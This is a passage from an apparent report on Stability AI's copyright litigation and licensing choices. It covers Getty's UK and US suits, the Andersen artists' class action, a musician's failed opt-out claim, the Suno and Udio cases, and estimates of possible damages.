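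Newton-Rex's argument is stronger for stock photographs than for most books. Getty sells pictures to advertising agencies and media companies, and Stability AI sells image tools to the same kinds of customers. A novel written by a chatbot is a much less direct substitute for any particular novel.

### Why the company treated music differently

A company can pay for music and defend its unpaid use of pictures without contradicting itself legally, because it may buy permission to avoid a lawsuit even if it believes the law doesn't require it.

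A lawsuit was much more likely in music than in images, because the few companies that control most commercial recordings had already sued Napster. When Harmonai, Stability AI's music research group, released an early audio model in 2022, it warned that diffusion models were prone to memorising their training examples, so releasing one trained on copyrighted music could cause legal problems. Stable Diffusion is also a diffusion model, so the warning applied to images too.

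The number of owners was another obstacle. LAION's collection listed 5.85 billion images, about 4,600 times the number of recordings behind the largest Stable Audio 3.0 models and too many for anyone to negotiate with every owner. But a smaller licensed image model was possible, and Getty launched one in 2023 using its own library. Stability AI would have had to pay for the images, and its model would probably have been weaker and come out later. The company seems to have treated music differently more because of cost and the risk of a lawsuit than because of any principle about music.

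### Getty's case in London

Getty sued Stability AI in London in 2023, saying the company had used its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. British copyright law covers copying that happens in Britain, and by the time of the trial Getty accepted that there was no evidence of anyone training the model there. It dropped the training claim, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. Getty also dropped its claim about the pictures the model produced, after Stability AI blocked the prompts in question.

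That left "secondary infringement", which covers importing or distributing an infringing copy that someone else made. Getty had to show that Stable Diffusion was an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability AI knew this or had reason to believe it. On November 4, 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article could be intangible, such as software, but ruled that the model was not an infringing copy (SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*). She described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory).

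Getty won a small part of the case. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with distorted Getty watermarks, and the judge found that this had infringed Getty's trade marks. Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the infringement limited and historical.

In December 2025 the judge let Getty appeal on the copyright point but refused Stability AI permission to appeal on trade marks, according to Popple and Acton (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing. Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette that Getty argues an "infringing copy" does not have to be an actual copy. The law treats an imported article as infringing if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. On Getty's reading, a model could meet that test because of how its makers trained it, even if it contained no photographs.

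The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, but the court appears not to have ruled by early December. If Getty wins, AI companies will find it much harder to avoid British copyright law by training a model abroad and then offering it in Britain. Stability AI would probably face more legal risk from later versions of Stable Diffusion than from the first, because the judge found that CompVis had published the original weights.

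Neither outcome will settle whether the training itself was lawful. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the judge at the High Court of England and Wales insisted that her order describe Getty's training claims as "fought all the way to closing submissions and then abandoned". She wanted to stop anyone, in Britain or elsewhere, from suggesting that she had ruled on them. Stability AI therefore can't present its London victory to an American court as a decision that training on Getty's photographs was legal.

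### Getty's case in California

Getty's American case does cover the use of its photographs in training. Getty first sued in Delaware on February 3, 2023. It withdrew that suit on August 14, 2025, and filed a new one the same day in northern California, where Stability AI accepted that the court had jurisdiction. Getty accuses the company of copying more than 12 million photographs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026).

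The complaint contains seven claims, one for copyright infringement and most of the others about the watermarks. Stability AI (2025) asked the court to dismiss all of them except the copyright claim. It probably did not challenge that claim because fair use usually depends on evidence, which a judge does not consider so early in a case.

On April 23, 2026, Judge Trina Thompson dismissed only one claim, in which Getty accused Stability AI of providing false copyright information in the form of the distorted watermarks. She accepted that Getty had adequately alleged that the company knew about them. But the law also requires an intent to cause or hide infringement, and Getty had treated the watermarks as an accidental by-product of training in its own complaint. She gave Getty two weeks to rewrite the claim, according to the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to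 Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

The trademark claims survived because customers who see a Getty watermark on an AI picture might think Getty and Stability AI are connected. Stability AI argued that these were really copyright claims, but the judge disagreed because Getty was complaining that Stability AI had put Getty's mark on its own product.

The copyright claim is going ahead because Stability AI had not challenged it. The judge therefore did not have to consider it, although Bloomberg Law reported that she had also found it strong enough to continue. No judge has yet assessed the claim's merits, and there appears to have been no further significant ruling by December 2026.

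### The artists' class action

Cartoonist Sarah Andersen and two other artists, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art-sharing site DeviantArt in January 2023. The case is a proposed class action, meaning the artists want to represent a much larger group of people with similar claims. They say the companies copied their work to train or use Stable Diffusion, which can now imitate their styles.

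Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the artists' complaint in his October 2023 *Order on Motions to Dismiss and Strike*, calling it "defective in numerous respects." American artists normally have to register a work with the Copyright Office before they can sue over it, and Andersen was the only plaintiff who had done so. That limited the case to 16 collections of her work, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2023). At that stage, she did not have to list which of her drawings Stability AI had used, because her name brought up results on haveibeentrained.com, a site that searches AI training data.

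The artists filed a stronger complaint that added plaintiffs and named Runway as a fourth defendant. In August 2024, Orrick let their main copyright claims continue in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. One claim was that Stability AI had encouraged others to infringe by distributing a model that contained the artists' work. To support it, the artists quoted Mostaque's boast that Stable Diffusion compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into two gigabytes and could recreate any of them.

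Mostaque's boast cannot be literally true, because two gigabytes shared among a billion images would leave two bytes for each, and the colour of a single pixel normally takes three. But a model can memorise a few pictures that appear many times in its training data. In 2023 a team led by Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, tested 350,000 of the most frequently repeated training images and recovered near-identical copies of about a hundred from Stable Diffusion. The London judge's description is therefore right for nearly all of the pictures. The artists may be able to prove that the model contains copies of some, but they would still have to show that their own pictures were among them.

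Stability AI can still argue that the training was fair use. Judge Orrick plans to consider requests to decide the case without a trial at the same hearing as the request to certify the class. In February 2026, the artists had that hearing moved from November 4, 2026, to February 17, 2027, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026). On September 28, 2026, Orrick granted them another delay, to September 29, 2027 (PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026)), more than four and a half years after the case began.

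### The musician who tried to opt out

One lawsuit concerned music. Jerry Anders, who performs as Anders Manga, had supplied recordings to AudioSparx, the stock library that supplied most of the music used to train Stable Audio. In late December 2025, representing himself, he sued Stability AI and AudioSparx's owner, Navarr Enterprises, in North Carolina. He alleged that he had opted out of the AI training deal that year and later repeated the request through a lawyer, but that the companies kept using his music (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musician Anders Manga (Jerry Anders) files pro se copyright complaint* (2025)).

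The judge dismissed the case within three months, on March 23, 2026, because Manga's contract gave AudioSparx a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to sub-license his music "for all types of commercial and consumer uses". The contract was about ten years old, but the judge considered the last phrase broad enough to cover AI training.

Manga asked the judge to reconsider, citing the companies' public statements that artists had to opt in to the AI programme, or at least could opt out. The judge refused on May 6, ruling in *Anders v. Stability AI US Services Corporation* (US District Court for the Western District of North Carolina, 2026) that the statements had not changed the contract. The contract gave artists ten days to opt out of new distribution deals and left later removals to AudioSparx's discretion. The judge did not need to decide whether Manga had received a reasonable chance to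 leave, which he and the companies still disputed. No appeal appears to have followed.

AudioSparx's owner then asked for $52,152 in legal fees. In a separate order, the US District Court for the Western District of North Carolina denied the request, noting that Manga appeared to have earned less than $100 in royalties over the ten years. The judge also wrote that the companies might be partly responsible for the confusion about opting out.

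If Manga had won, Stability AI could no longer have called its audio training data "fully licensed", at least not for the models trained on his music. Other artists who had tried to leave might also have sued.

The ruling supports the claim that training data is "licensed" but makes that claim less reassuring. A licence can come from a contract an artist signed years before anyone was building music generators, and it can remain valid after the artist objects. An opt-out gives artists little protection unless their contract guarantees it.

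### What Suno and Udio paid for not asking

Record companies' lawsuits against Suno and Udio show what a licence is worth to an AI music company. Universal and Sony sued Suno in Massachusetts in June 2024 and have since asked to add 61,026 recordings to the case, which Suno opposes, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jamendo drops its copyright infringement lawsuit against Suno*. American law normally allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. These recordings alone could therefore cost Suno between $46 million and $9.2 billion, compared with its valuation of $5.4 billion. Both sides' requests for a ruling without a trial are due on January 8, 2027, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment in UMG Recordings v. Suno pushed back* (2026).

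Sony is also still suing Udio, and in April 2026 a judge let it pursue a claim that Udio had bypassed YouTube's protections to download songs (Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal Bid* (2026)). Such a claim threatens even a company that wins on fair use, because it concerns how the company obtained the music. In a similar dispute over books, a judge approved of Anthropic's training but not of its library of pirated copies, and the company settled. Stability AI faces less risk here because AudioSparx supplied the recordings itself.

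AI music companies that settle with record companies after their product becomes popular may have to change it. Udio gave up downloads and Suno agreed to retire its original model as part of their deals. Stability AI had no comparable popular product to change when it approached Universal and Warner.

In July 2026 Suno also lost a case in Munich to GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers. The court found that Suno had infringed copyright in six songs by copying them for training, storing them in its model and offering the model to the public, and through the music it generated. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to an MP3, which loses some detail but still contains the song. They also decided that American fair use law did not excuse Suno's training.

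The Munich court's reasoning conflicts with the London judgment on whether a model can contain copies. Part of the difference may come from the evidence, since it is easier to argue that a model contains a copy of a song when it can reproduce a recognisable version. A German court could still apply the same reasoning to any pictures that someone extracted from Stable Diffusion. This makes licences more valuable to a company that sells in several countries, because a defence that works in London may fail in Munich.

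### What a music licence cannot fix

A licence protects Stability AI only from copyright claims by the company that grants it. The table is based on the assumption that the three major record labels agree to let Stability AI train future models on their recordings.

| Possible claim | Would the licence settle it? |
|---|---|
| Getty or an artist sues over Stable Diffusion | No, because the majors do not own the pictures |
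| A major finds one of its songs in the data for an earlier audio model | Only if it also agreed to give up claims over past use |
| A songwriter's publisher objects to training on a licensed recording | Only if the licence also covers the composition |
| A user generates something very close to a famous song | Only if the licence covers the model's output as well as its training |

If Stability AI pays to license songs, Getty could also argue that a similar market exists for photographs and that unpaid training deprives it of fees. This argument may not help Getty much. The judges in the Anthropic and Meta cases both refused to count lost training fees as harm, and the Meta judge thought the argument circular, because owners can charge such fees only if developers need permission.

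### How much the image cases could cost

None of the filings against Stability AI gives a reliable total for damages. At the usual minimum of $750 per work, damages for about 101,000 photographs would use up the entire $76 million Series B. That is less than 1% of the number Getty says the company copied.

In a newer case, Evox Productions, which photographs cars, has sued Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt in California over at least 100,000 pictures (Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*). At the same minimum of $750 per picture, damages would come to $75 million, although the defendants might share them.

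These figures assume that the fair use defense fails and that every photograph qualifies. American owners can usually claim these fixed sums only for works they registered before the infringement began, and a court may count a whole collection as one work. If each of Andersen's 16 collections counted as one work, they would bring between $12,000 and $2.4 million in total. More artists have since joined, and a class could include thousands of others, but the filings give no basis for estimating how many works would qualify.

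A heavy defeat could threaten a company of Stability AI's size, though it may well win on fair use or settle for far less. More claims are possible. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports eight new AI copyright lawsuits in that month.

The 2024 rescue dealt with unpaid suppliers, but it could not remove the claims of Getty and the artists, who had not agreed to drop them. Getty's California lawsuit names the British company, its American parent and a US services company, so the parent's money could be at risk too. Companies normally record a lawsuit as a liability only when they expect to lose and can estimate the cost. Stability AI could therefore show no debt on its balance sheet and still have to pay more than it raised in its last funding round.
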